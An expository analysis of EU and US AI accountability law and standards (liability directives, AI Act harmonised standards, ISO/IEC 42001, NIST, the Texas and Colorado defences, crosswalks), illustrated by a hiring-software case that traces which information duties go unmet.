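Civil liability lets a victim sue a company for compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for damage from a defective product even if they weren't careless.

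Suppose a hospital uses AI software to write discharge summaries, and one summary omits a patient's penicillin allergy. Her next doctor prescribes penicillin, and she has a severe reaction. She would normally have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but the evidence is on the vendor's computers. The directive helps her in four ways:

1. If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets.
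2. If the vendor doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the software was defective.
3. The court also presumes a defect if she shows that the software breached mandatory safety requirements intended to prevent this kind of damage. Some of the AI Act's requirements could qualify.
4. If the case is so complex that she still faces excessive difficulty, she may only have to show that a defect, or its causal link to her injury, is likely.

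The vendor can rebut these presumptions, but they still give it a strong incentive to keep good records, because without logs it can't easily show that its software worked properly.

The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. A woman who loses a job opportunity because of a biased CV scorer has suffered none of these, so she would have to use discrimination law. Under that law, an employer must disprove discrimination once she establishes facts that suggest it, but those facts are hard to obtain. In *Meister* (2012), the CJEU held that EU law doesn't entitle a rejected applicant to find out whether the employer hired someone else, although a court may take into account the employer's refusal to disclose any information.

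The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, might have helped her more. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems suspected of causing damage and, under some conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The proposal covered fault-based claims under national law, which could include discrimination claims. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. As a result, EU law now makes it easier for a patient injured by an AI system to obtain evidence than for an applicant treated unfairly by one.

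### What researchers study

Research on accountability also seems to neglect redress. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the literature on accountability for applications of large language models, starting from Bovens's definition. The researchers searched five academic databases for peer-reviewed work in English published between January 2022 and March 2026, and found 3,825 records after removing duplicates. Screening left 122 studies, including nine found by following citations. The researchers analysed 12 laws, standards and other regulatory documents separately.

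The researchers divided accountability into five dimensions and coded which ones each study treated in substance:

- disclosure and justification
- human oversight
- organisational governance
- moral and professional responsibility
- enforcement and redress, meaning whether anyone investigates failures, corrects them, imposes sanctions and compensates victims.

The studies covered disclosure and oversight most often, and enforcement and redress least often. The researchers warn that without enforcement and redress, accountability risks becoming purely rhetorical. They don't report how many studies covered each dimension, so the size of the difference is unknown.

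Their search method may also exaggerate the finding. Each record had to contain at least one term from a list that included "oversight", "audit", "traceability" and "governance", but not "liability", "redress", "enforcement" or "sanction". It also had to mention a sector or use, such as healthcare or law. The search could easily have missed a legal article about compensation for harm from chatbots. More than half of the 122 studies came from the databases of two computing and engineering associations, where legal scholars seldom publish. The finding is therefore better evidence about technical and applied research than about legal scholarship.

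The quality of the evidence was modest. Chaturvedi and colleagues rated 28 studies as high quality, 71 as medium and 23 as purely conceptual, and they found few that tested whether oversight stops harmful outputs. They also wrongly treat the AI Act's high-risk duties as having applied since August 2026.

### Whether roles let companies blame each other

The main objection to defining accountability by role is that each company can blame another. In the hospital example, the hospital might argue that it relied on the vendor, and the vendor might argue that the underlying model left out the allergy. The model's developer might say that its terms prohibit medical use. All three statements could be true, and each company could claim to have met the OECD's principle in its own role.

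Bovens describes a similar difficulty inside public bodies, which he calls the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision that outsiders can't tell who is to blame. One solution is to hold the organisation as a whole accountable and let it deal with its own staff. That works within the hospital or the vendor, but not between them, because no single organisation includes both. Chaturvedi and colleagues think accountability most often breaks down between the company using a model and the model's developer. The company using the model can choose another one, negotiate better terms or rely on regulation, but it can't give the developer orders.

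One argument for letting the companies divide the work is that only they know enough to do it sensibly. Whether the hospital or the vendor should check summaries for missing allergies depends on who can see the full medical record, who can change the software and how much time the doctors have. A legislator can't settle this for every product. ISO/IEC 22989, which lets responsibility arise from an agreement, and the written contracts under Article 25 both allow the companies to decide.

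This is a good argument for letting companies divide up tasks, but a weak one for letting them decide who answers to the public. The patient has no say in their contract, and a large model developer can often impose its terms on a small vendor. The Product Liability Directive separates the two questions. If the vendor and the model's developer are both liable for the same damage, the patient can claim the full amount from either, and the companies can't use their contract to exclude or limit what they owe her. If the damage is €100,000, she could recover all of it from the vendor, which might then recover €40,000 from the developer under their contract or national law.

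The AI Act gives each company a default role, so a regulator knows where to start. But a company that rebrands a system can agree to divide the duties differently, and the original provider can opt out of helping a company that turns its system into a high-risk one. The OECD and NIST set no default roles. An organisation that follows either should therefore name, in its contracts and in what it tells the public, one company that will answer complaints even while the others dispute who was at fault.

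## When meeting one framework counts as meeting another

A company that follows NIST's framework or holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has good reason to want that work to count under other frameworks or laws. This can happen in three ways. A regulator can approve a technical standard as a way to comply with a law. A legislature can offer a legal defence to companies that follow a voluntary framework. Or someone can publish a crosswalk, a table that matches the provisions of one framework with those of another, so that companies can reuse their evidence. A crosswalk has no legal force, and the other two routes cover less than a company might expect.

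### How a standard gains legal force in the EU

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally set only essential requirements and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman (2026) and the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describe how this works for the AI Act:

1. The Commission sends a request to the European standards bodies. For high-risk systems, it asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including logging, transparency, human oversight and quality management.
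2. JTC 21, a joint committee of the two bodies, writes the drafts. Experts join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend as observers but don't draft or vote.
3. National members and other interested parties comment on each draft in a public enquiry. A formal vote normally follows.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and its own request.
5. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. An annex shows which clauses of the standard correspond to which requirements of the Act.

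Once the standard is cited, a company that follows it is presumed to conform to the requirements the standard covers, and an authority that doubts this has to disprove it. Until then, even a company that follows the standard fully has to show that it meets the Act.

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service in *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026). The Commission announced the first citation, for the quality management standard EN 18286, on 19 October 2026, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists the other standards as drafts in July, and the Parliament's research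 service found them still in development in October.

| Subject | Standard | Latest position | Presumption of conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | Published and cited | Yes, for Article 17 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft | No |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Draft | No |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Draft | No |
| Types of information about AI systems | EN ISO/IEC 12792 | Published but not cited | No |

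A vendor of CV-scoring software can therefore use EN 18286 to show that it has the quality management system required by Article 17, including a list of who is responsible for what. Following the standard creates no presumption that the vendor's logs are adequate or that employers can interpret its scores. The vendor could truthfully advertise that it follows the AI Act's first harmonised standard, and a customer could easily take this to mean that the software complies with the Act.

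Older guidance may also use outdated draft numbers. In an earlier Portail Qualité sheet, prEN 18229-1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, while prEN 18229-2 covered accuracy and robustness. JTC 21 has since split the first document into three, so prEN 18229-2 is now the draft on transparency.

EN ISO/IEC 12792 is the easiest of these standards to misjudge because it covers transparency and has "EN" in its name. The "EN" shows that CEN adopted it, which is not the same as citation by the European Commission. Its present form would probably make citation for Article 13 difficult. The Commission's checklist says a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and ISO/IEC 12792 lets each organisation decide what level of transparency is appropriate.

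Developers of general-purpose models have no harmonised standard to follow either, and by October 2026 the Commission hadn't asked for one. It points developers to the code of practice, which can help them show compliance but, as the Parliament's research service stresses, doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 does not satisfy the Act

The Commission examined using ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 and rejected the idea, even though EU bodies prefer to adopt international standards where they can. The standard had been available since 2023, and using it would have saved years of work and pleased companies that already had a certificate.

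*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, by the Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, describes what the Act needs from its standards. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission gave its specific objections to ISO/IEC 42001, finding "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in what they mean by risk and what their management systems are for.

ISO/IEC 22989 and the AI Act define risk differently. ISO/IEC 22989 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. The AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) explains that this means harm to public interests and fundamental rights protected by EU law.

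Suppose the CV vendor's main objective is to increase sales. Its software wrongly rejects some qualified women, but customers haven't noticed. If its servers failed, it would lose several contracts. A risk register based on the vendor's objectives could rank the server failure first. A register based on the Act would have to start with the harm to the women. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess how their systems affect people, so a careful company wouldn't ignore that harm. But the company sets its own criteria for accepting risks.

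ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI well by its own standards, whereas Article 17 is about complying with the Act. The Commission therefore asked for a new standard, which became EN 18286. Any management-system standard would also have trouble covering most of the Act's other requirements, because the Commission's checklist calls for requirements on a product's design and properties, not on a company's competence or resources.

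The European committee, JTC 21, has also moved away from its international counterpart in other areas. By September 2024, it had declined to develop two key standards for the Act jointly with ISO/IEC, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation. In February 2025, about a dozen officials from the Commission, including its Joint Research Centre, reviewed all the European drafts and found that these had defects too, in the detail of their technical requirements, how they fitted together and what each one covered.

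An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate still helps a company prepare for the Act, because much of the work behind it, such as assigning responsibilities and keeping records, is useful for both. But the company has to check that work against EN 18286 clause by clause, and it can't present the certificate to an authority as proof of compliance.

### Speed and scrutiny

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up standards development by letting themselves publish a draft without a formal vote if its public enquiry has a positive result. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. When the vote is skipped, any comments from the enquiry are held for the next version of the standard, which JTC 21 starts preparing immediately after publication.

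JTC 21 could therefore publish a standard that it knows has a fault. If the Commission then cited the standard, companies could benefit from the presumption of conformity until a corrected version replaced it. The main safeguard is the Commission's review before citation. Member states and the European Parliament can also object after citation, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

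Critics also object to who writes the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that large technology companies dominated JTC 21 and that the public couldn't find out whom the experts worked for. The European Commission replied that it had no record of the experts' employers. It cited a survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. But "independents" might include consultants, and the complaint was partly about consultants who don't disclose their clients.

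The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, considered the Commission's review of the standards meaningful, and encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The decision supports the Commission's role as a check on the process but leaves open the campaigners' question about who employs the experts.

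If the standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications" under Article 41 of the Act. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so but would reconsider if it found a finished standard unsatisfactory. It could also fill gaps with guidance, although following guidance creates no presumption of conformity.

### Legal defences in Colorado and Texas

American states have tried a simpler method: naming a voluntary framework in a statute and giving companies some credit for following it. Colorado's original AI Act offered a defence to a company that discovered and cured its own violation, provided it also complied with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. Colorado repealed and replaced that Act in 2026, so a company that had adopted NIST's framework mainly for this defence would have lost its reason for doing so, even though the framework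 had not changed.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised risk management framework for AI. The Act doesn't name ISO/IEC 42001, but a company could plausibly argue that the standard qualifies.

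The Texas defence gives companies only a modest reason to follow a framework. A company that discovers a violation through testing or feedback from someone else can have a defence without following any framework. A company that never discovers the violation can't use this defence, even if it follows NIST's profile perfectly.

Companies may also find it hard to prove "substantial" compliance with a document that has no compulsory parts and no pass mark. Suppose a company has carried out half of the suggested actions and written down why the others don't suit its product. Its lawyer could argue that NIST intends companies to use the profile this way, while the state attorney general, who enforces the Act, could argue that half isn't substantial.

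Because the Texas Act refers to the most recent version of the NIST profile, NIST can change what the defence requires without a vote in Texas. This keeps the law up to date but exposes Texan companies to political decisions in Washington about the profile's contents.

Neither state made NIST's definitions binding. Under these laws, following a framework is evidence that a company was careful, but a company that is transparent in NIST's sense may still not have made every disclosure that state law requires.

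### Matching one duty across three texts

Crosswalks are much more common than legal recognition because anyone can write one. Information for users is a good test of a crosswalk because NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act all cover it. NIST's framework covers it mainly in section 3.4. ISO/IEC 42001 has the relevant controls in Annex A.8 and guidance on applying them in Annex B. Article 13(3) of the Act lists what the provider of a high-risk system must include in the instructions for deployers.

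The table below shows how fully each of the other two texts matches the eleven items in the instructions for use. A match is full if the other text covers essentially the whole item, partial if it covers some of it, and missing if it covers none.

| Item in Article 13(3) | NIST section 3.4 | ISO/IEC 42001 Annex A.8, with its guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Name and contact details of the provider and any authorised representative | Missing | Partial: contact information only |
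| Intended purpose | Full | Full |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Missing | Partial: accuracy and performance |
| Circumstances that could create risks, including misuse | Missing | Partial: potential harms from the impact assessment |
| Help with explaining and interpreting output | Partial: information about outputs | Partial: how the system works |
| Performance for particular groups | Missing | Partial: harms and benefits for particular groups |
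| Input data and training data | Partial: training data | Missing |
| Changes planned in advance | Missing | Partial: updates and changes in general |
| Human oversight | Missing | Full |
| Computing resources, lifetime and maintenance | Missing | Full |
| Collecting and interpreting logs | Missing | Missing |
| Total | 1 full, 2 partial, 8 missing | 3 full, 6 partial, 2 missing |

By this count, ISO/IEC 42001 covers at least part of nine items and NIST covers at least part of three. A company with good ISO/IEC 42001 documentation would seem to already have most of its Article 13 instructions.

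But the table shows only which topics the texts share. Under control A.8.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation must determine and provide the "necessary" information, and the detailed items come from guidance on what this information can include. A certified vendor could decide that its customers don't need to know the system's expected lifetime and leave it out. NIST's framework is voluntary throughout. If the table counted only what a company must always provide, neither text would match Article 13(3) on any of the eleven items.

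The result also depends on which provisions a crosswalk includes. Elsewhere in its framework, NIST recommends documenting a system's limits, its performance and the arrangements for human oversight. Including those passages would turn several of the missing items into matches. But much of that documentation is for the organisation's own use, whereas Article 13 is meant to get the information to the customer. Someone who wanted to show that NIST's framework covers the Act could therefore produce a much more favourable table without writing anything false.

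A match in one direction doesn't guarantee a match in the other. A vendor whose instructions fully meet Article 13 would still have work to do for ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST. ISO/IEC 42001 also covers telling users about incidents and giving outsiders a way to report harm, and NIST's definition includes who decided to deploy a system. Article 13(3) lists none of these, though other articles of the Act address some of the same topics.

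The recipients of the information also differ. A job applicant who types her details into the vendor's online form falls within NIST's definition, but Article 13 does not entitle her to any information because it covers only deployers. A crosswalk with a row called "information for users" would hide this difference.

### A more careful mapping

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* avoids some of these problems. It groups the Act's obligations under eleven headings, divides each group into smaller requirements, and assigns each requirement a specific check with a source. It labels each check as either a control, such as a documented procedure, or a test of how the system behaves, so a company can see whether it has shown that its product works or only that it has a policy.

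A single framework may contribute little to the mapping. Only one of the seven checks for human oversight relies on ISO/IEC 42001, and it covers whether the organisation has defined and documented its oversight arrangements. The other six, such as confirming that a person can take control of the system at any time, come from academic research, an auditors' manual and the GDPR.

It also shows how a mapping can add duties. One of the seven checks is whether users can give or withhold consent to the use of AI. Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires that people can supervise a high-risk system and intervene, but it doesn't require users' consent. The paper acknowledges that it includes requirements its five researchers derived from the Act as well as those the Act states, and that other interpretations are possible. But a company that copied only the table could spend money on a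 consent screen because it believed Article 14 required one.

### Attempts at a common vocabulary

Crosswalks would be easier to write if the frameworks used words in the same way, and several groups have tried to bring this about.

Experts working for the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council selected 65 terms for the first edition of their glossary. For each term, they listed any European and American definitions they had, then chose or wrote a final one. This worked well for technical terms such as "model training", for which they adopted the ISO/IEC definition. It worked less well for "adversarial machine learning". The European definition described an input designed to make a model fail, while the American one described the practice of designing algorithms that resist such attacks. The final definition covers both the attack and the defence.

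The experts didn't aim for complete harmonisation, and they left out terms that legislators were still defining, so as not to interfere. This was sensible, but it limited what the list could achieve, because a disagreement over a term in a statute can decide whether someone has broken the law, which a disagreement over "big data" rarely does.

ISO and IEC have not always defined terms consistently across their own documents. The *Trustworthiness characteristics matrix*, drawn up while ISO/IEC 42001 was still a draft, tracks 20 documents, most of them from the same committee. It records which ones define a term, borrow a definition or only give guidance. A 2020 report on testing defines transparency as the "level of accessibility to the algorithm and data". In ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary standard, transparency is about giving appropriate information to relevant stakeholders. A company that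 supplies an excellent manual but keeps its algorithm secret could therefore meet the vocabulary standard's definition without meeting the testing report's.

Definitions of "autonomy" also differ. In the testing report, a system is autonomous if it can work for long periods without human intervention, which would include a warehouse robot that runs all night. Under ISO/IEC 22989, an autonomous system must be able to change its own goal or intended area of use, which the robot probably can't do. Another report from 2020 defines "value" twice, once as a unit of data and once as a belief that an organisation holds.

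The matrix marks many of the older definitions as deprecated, so the committee was clearly trying to settle on one set. However, its 2025 specification on explainability uses a different definition from the one in ISO/IEC 22989. The committee also had fewer definitions to choose from for auditing, as the matrix's row for traceability is blank and there is no row for auditability.

The OECD's due diligence guidance instead has a glossary with eight entries, on terms such as "risk", "stakeholders" and "due diligence". Each gives the OECD's usage, compares it with that of other frameworks, and explains how to read the term in the guidance. For example, NIST calls one stage of risk management "map", ISO 31000 calls it "scope", and the OECD uses "define" or "identify". The OECD treats these as broadly the same activity and doesn't ask anyone to change their wording.

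None of the glossary's eight entries covers transparency, explainability, auditability or accountability. The comparisons are also so brief that they miss important differences. According to the glossary, the EU, NIST and others adopt, refer to or "only slightly deviate from" the OECD's definition of an AI system. But one of those deviations can decide whether the Act applies. The Act covers only systems that infer how to generate their outputs, a condition missing from NIST's definition.

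JTC 21 is preparing an overview of the European standards that will include key terms and definitions. It will be purely informative and won't create any presumption of conformity, according to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*. It may help readers navigate the standards, but it can't resolve conflicts between definitions.

### One vocabulary or several

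Supporters of a single vocabulary want to spare companies repeated work and conflicting advice. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) draws on an analysis of more than 500 AI standards and finds that having so many leaves organisations confused about which to follow and encourages superficial compliance. The EU-U.S. experts expected shared terms to increase legal certainty and reduce costs. Customers would benefit too, because a hospital comparing a European supplier with an American one could assume that both meant the same thing by "transparent".

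However, a shared term only helps if everyone can use it for the same purpose. If everyone adopted the OECD's broad wording on accountability, courts would have to work out who owes what to whom. Adopting the Act's wording would instead put European legal roles into voluntary frameworks, where they would mean little to a US company. Agreeing on a term can also hide the difficulty of turning contested ideas such as fairness and transparency into technical requirements, which Schiff counts among the main obstacles to harmonisation.

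A large number of standards is not a problem in itself. Schiff cites a study that found more than 250 technical standards involved in a single laptop. Manufacturers cope because most of those standards cover different parts of the machine. But several AI frameworks cover the same duty in slightly different ways.

Keeping separate terms and mapping them is more realistic, but someone has to maintain the mappings. *SCITUS*, which matches NIST's framework with Canadian federal and provincial rules, grew from 31 controls in June 2025 to 57 in July 2026, partly because the rules had changed. A company still using the first version would lack many of the current controls. *SCITUS* also comes from a company with a commercial interest in it, and its matches don't bind any Canadian regulator.

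It is probably best for frameworks to share technical vocabulary but keep their own definitions of transparency, explainability, auditability and accountability. Little is lost if the EU and the US agree on what "model training" means. For the four concepts, a mapping table that records the differences is safer than a common definition that hides them. Each row should cite the exact provision and version on both sides, state whether the company must or may provide the item, name who receives it, and list what the match leaves out.

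The annex to a harmonised standard comes closest to making compliance with one framework count as compliance with another. The Commission has checked this crosswalk between the standard and the law, and an authority has to respect it. Companies can't expect the same assurance from a table on a consultant's website. They can ask who checked the table, when, and against which version of each text, but every partial match still leaves them work to do.

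## A hiring system under each framework: which duties go unmet

The European Commission uses hiring as an example of why Europe needs the AI Act. People often cannot find out why an AI system reached a result, so a rejected applicant may not know whether the system treated her unfairly. Following one applicant's case through all the frameworks shows who could get an answer, from whom and when.

### The case

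Suppose an employer in Belgium advertises for an accountant and receives 240 applications. It ranks them with software that a small vendor built on another company's general-purpose model. The software ranks one applicant 212th. The recruiter reads the top 30 CVs and rejects everyone else.

The applicant has nine years' experience, but the software counted only three. The model's developer had updated it a month earlier, and nobody has noticed that the new version tends to skip jobs listed in a side column.

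*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of product with a bank's compliance and software teams. It divides the process into five stages: extracting information from the CV, converting it into numbers, scoring, shortlisting and the final human decision. Here, the error occurs in the first stage, but the recruiter sees only the ranking.

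The applicant, the recruiter, the vendor's engineers and a regulator all want to know why the applicant ranked so low. The developer knows what it changed in the model, and the vendor's logs list the jobs the software found. The applicant could quickly spot the mistake if somebody showed her what the software had read.

### What each person can ask for today

The table gives the position on 5 December 2026. It assumes that the companies have adopted the voluntary frameworks.

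| | OECD principles | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 and 12792 | IEEE 7001 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Reasons where feasible and a way to challenge the result, from the companies involved, after the ranking | Information about the system, from the vendor or employer, at any stage, if she counts as interacting with it | Whatever the vendor or employer considers appropriate, when it chooses | Information at the level the vendor has adopted for the general public | Nothing certain about the ranking |
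| Recruiter | Capabilities and limits, from the vendor, at no set time | Information suited to the role, from the vendor, at any stage | Information the vendor considers necessary, when it chooses | At least a user manual, from the vendor, if it has adopted level 1 | Support for AI literacy, from the employer, now |
| Vendor's engineers | Meaningful information about the model, from the developer, at no set time | Information suited to their role, from the developer, at any stage | Model documentation, with contents the developer selects | Nothing, because engineers aren't one of the five groups | Annex XII information, from the developer, when they intend to build on the model |
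| Regulator | Answers to inquiries, from the companies involved | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Records for investigators, at the level the vendor has adopted | Annex XI documentation, from the developer, on request |

The OECD's principles offer the applicant the most, but she can't enforce them. The AI Act may give her nothing. Article 50 requires notice only for systems that interact directly with people, and software that ranks CVs after applicants upload them probably doesn't interact with them directly. She could invoke the right to an explanation in Article 86, but the employer could reply that this right depends on high-risk rules that don't apply yet.

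The employer does have to support the AI literacy of its staff, including the recruiter, taking into account the people on whom they will use the system. But the Digital Omnibus specifies that employers don't have to guarantee any particular level of literacy, and the recruiter wouldn't learn from a general course on AI that this product skips jobs.

The engineers' right to the Annex XII information is the clearest, but developers have until August 2027 to provide it for models that were on the market before August 2025.

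Which regulator supervises the system depends on who built each part. The AI Office supervises the developer's model, but a national authority supervises the vendor's software, so neither automatically sees the whole chain. If the developer had built the ranking software itself, the AI Office would generally have supervised both. National authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, notes that these powers can be used only once member states have set up the authorities. In the summer, the Future of Privacy Forum found that only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had notified the Commission that they had definitively designated a contact point.

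### What changes in December 2027

The postponed duties for hiring systems apply from 2 December 2027. They change only the AI Act column:

| Recipient | What the AI Act adds | From whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Notice that a high-risk system helps make the decision | Employer | No time stated |
| Applicant | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Employer | On request |
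| Recruiter | Output that the employer's staff can interpret, and instructions for use | Vendor | Before the product goes on the market |
| Vendor's engineers | Information, technical access and other help under a written agreement | Developer | As the agreement provides |
| Regulator | Technical documentation, data and, if necessary, source code | Vendor | On request |

This should help the applicant considerably, because she can object at once if the employer explains that the software found three years' experience. But the employer might write only that "other candidates had stronger profiles" and argue that this gave her the main elements of the decision, even though she still couldn't find the error.

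The change may also help bodies that enforce discrimination law. Under Article 77, they can obtain documents created under the Act from the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the vendor or employer if necessary. An equality body could therefore read the vendor's bias tests even if an applicant couldn't.

However, the second table may never apply to this product, because the Act exempts older systems whose design doesn't change significantly. According to Cuatrecasas, one unit lawfully placed on the market before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. An employer that buys the software in 2029 could therefore receive an exempt product. Replacing the underlying model might end the exemption, but the Act doesn't specify whether a developer's routine update would.

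### Five kinds of gap

The two tables show five kinds of compliance gap, where a framework is meant to provide a protection but requires nobody to deliver it. Some gaps come from how the framework defines a term or role, some from which people and information it covers, and some from its dates.

| Gap | In this case | Cause | Where other law helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a duty towards the affected person | NIST and ISO/IEC don't ensure that anyone answers the applicant | Definition: "interacting" and "relevant" | The GDPR gives her access to her data |
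| Information stops partway along the supply chain | The developer gives its training methods to regulators but not to the vendor | Scope: Article 53 gives the two groups different information | The GDPR usually makes the vendor help the employer answer her |
| A duty exists but doesn't apply yet | The vendor owes no instructions under Article 13 | Date | The GDPR and discrimination law already apply |
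| Confidentiality defeats a duty | The developer withholds details as trade secrets | Scope: Article 53 protects trade secrets | Under the GDPR, an authority or court can weigh some claims of secrecy |
| Two parties can each assign a duty to the other | The vendor and developer each expect the other to test the update | Definition: accountability "according to role" | The employer remains answerable to the applicant |

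Data protection law gives the applicant her best option today. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, she can ask the employer for a copy of her personal data, which should include the work history the software extracted and the score it gave her. The employer normally has a month to reply. She has this right whether or not a human made the decision. She can also have inaccurate data corrected. She should ask quickly, because the vendor may delete its logs.

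She may also be entitled to an explanation under the GDPR. Nobody read her CV before the system rejected her, so she has a strong argument that the decision was solely automated.

Employers may often misjudge this point. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, a 2026 report from the UK's data protection regulator, draws on discussions with about 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its main finding, quoted by Chambers, was that many employers using automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions. Some thought their tools only supported decisions, according to the law firm Wiggin. Technology's Legal Edge (2026) reports that the regulator also found many employers' data protection impact assessments lacked the necessary detail. The employers took part voluntarily and UK law now differs somewhat from the EU's, so the report can't show how common the mistake is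 in Belgium.

The GDPR also helps information move along the supply chain. If the vendor processes CVs on the employer's behalf, their contract must require the vendor to help the employer respond to requests like the applicant's. This duty covers the data the software extracted from her CV, but not how the developer trained its model.

Article 25(4) of the AI Act will require a written agreement between the vendor and developer that is supposed to cover more, and the Digital Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine. But the companies can't meet this duty unless they both agree to terms. If negotiations fail, the vendor can complain that the developer refused to share enough, and the developer can reply that the vendor asked for too much. Standard terms would help an authority decide who was being unreasonable, but Punzi and colleagues note that the AI Office hasn't published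 its voluntary model terms.

Confidentiality is harder to overcome between the vendor and developer than between the vendor and employer, because Article 53 protects the developer's trade secrets, while Article 13 contains no exception for the vendor's. The CJEU's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* lets an authority or court examine information that a company withholds from an applicant, but this may not help if only the developer has that information. Under New York City's hiring law, vendors can also cite trade secrets to refuse to take part in bias audits, according to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026).

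Employment law offers less help with an ordinary mistake. If the software skipped jobs more often on women's CVs, a rejected woman could sue the employer for discrimination, and the employer couldn't escape liability by blaming the vendor. If the error affected men and women equally, that claim would fail. National rules may help earlier. In Germany, for example, a works council must approve an employer's guidelines for selecting staff, even when AI draws them up. The council could use that process to ask how the software reads CVs, but the process doesn't entitle an applicant to an answer.

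### Whether the information reaches those who need it

Duties to share information don't guarantee that people receive anything useful. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied what AI vendors tell local governments in the United States. They analysed 39 completed FactSheets (disclosure forms with 23 open questions) and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored each form from 1 to 3 for how much it disclosed.

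Vendors were best at describing what their products were for. Sixteen of the 39 forms got the top score on intended use and its limits, while 22 got the lowest score on training data. Buyers also need basic information about how well a product works, but 21 forms gave no performance results, including 18 that mentioned a measure of performance without giving a figure. In one form that did include a figure, the vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing".

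Vendors gave two main reasons for withholding information. Some feared that competitors would obtain their answers through public records laws. Others had built their products on models such as GPT-4 and couldn't get the information themselves. A private employer could reduce the first problem by signing a confidentiality agreement, but not the second. The forms were voluntary, and most of the products had nothing to do with hiring, so the figures are better evidence of what vendors choose to disclose than of what they will disclose under the AI Act.

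Companies that build on open models have similar trouble. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 developers who reuse models. Fewer than 32% of respondents traced a model's origins further back than the model it was directly based on. A vendor whose model is based on an already modified model may therefore not know where a fault began. The survey also found that information was often in the wrong place rather than missing, which should be much easier to fix than a dispute over trade secrets.

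*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found no meaningful relationship between an open model's popularity and the depth of its governance documentation, with popularity explaining less than 1% of the variation. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) surveyed developers who reuse models and found that 79% of respondents agreed that vague or absent guidelines hindered their efforts to reduce AI failures.

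Regulators can find out more when they audit vendors directly. The ICO audited providers of recruitment AI in 2024 and made almost 300 recommendations, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026). The ICO found tools that let recruiters filter candidates by protected characteristics, tools that inferred candidates' gender or ethnicity, and providers that kept data indefinitely. It used data protection law, so EU regulators with similar powers needn't wait until December 2027 to carry out similar audits.

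Together, these studies suggest that buyers can usually learn what a product is for but often can't learn how well it works or what its underlying model was trained on. None of the studies measured what European employers receive from vendors of hiring software.

### Whether testing can replace disclosure

Punzi and colleagues argue that vendors need more of the technical information that developers now give only to regulators, such as the reasons for key design choices. The vendor is still legally responsible for showing that its product complies, even if the developer holds some of the evidence.

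Sharma and Molamohammadi go further, concluding from a review of research and regulation that no single company could see enough to audit the whole system, even if all the companies cooperated. They also warn that every company might believe it complies while the combined system discriminates. For example, a program that extracts information from CVs may seem fair by itself but contribute to discrimination once another program ranks the results and an employer sets a cut-off. Similarly, in the Belgian case, the missing jobs would have mattered much less if the recruiter had read all 240 CVs.

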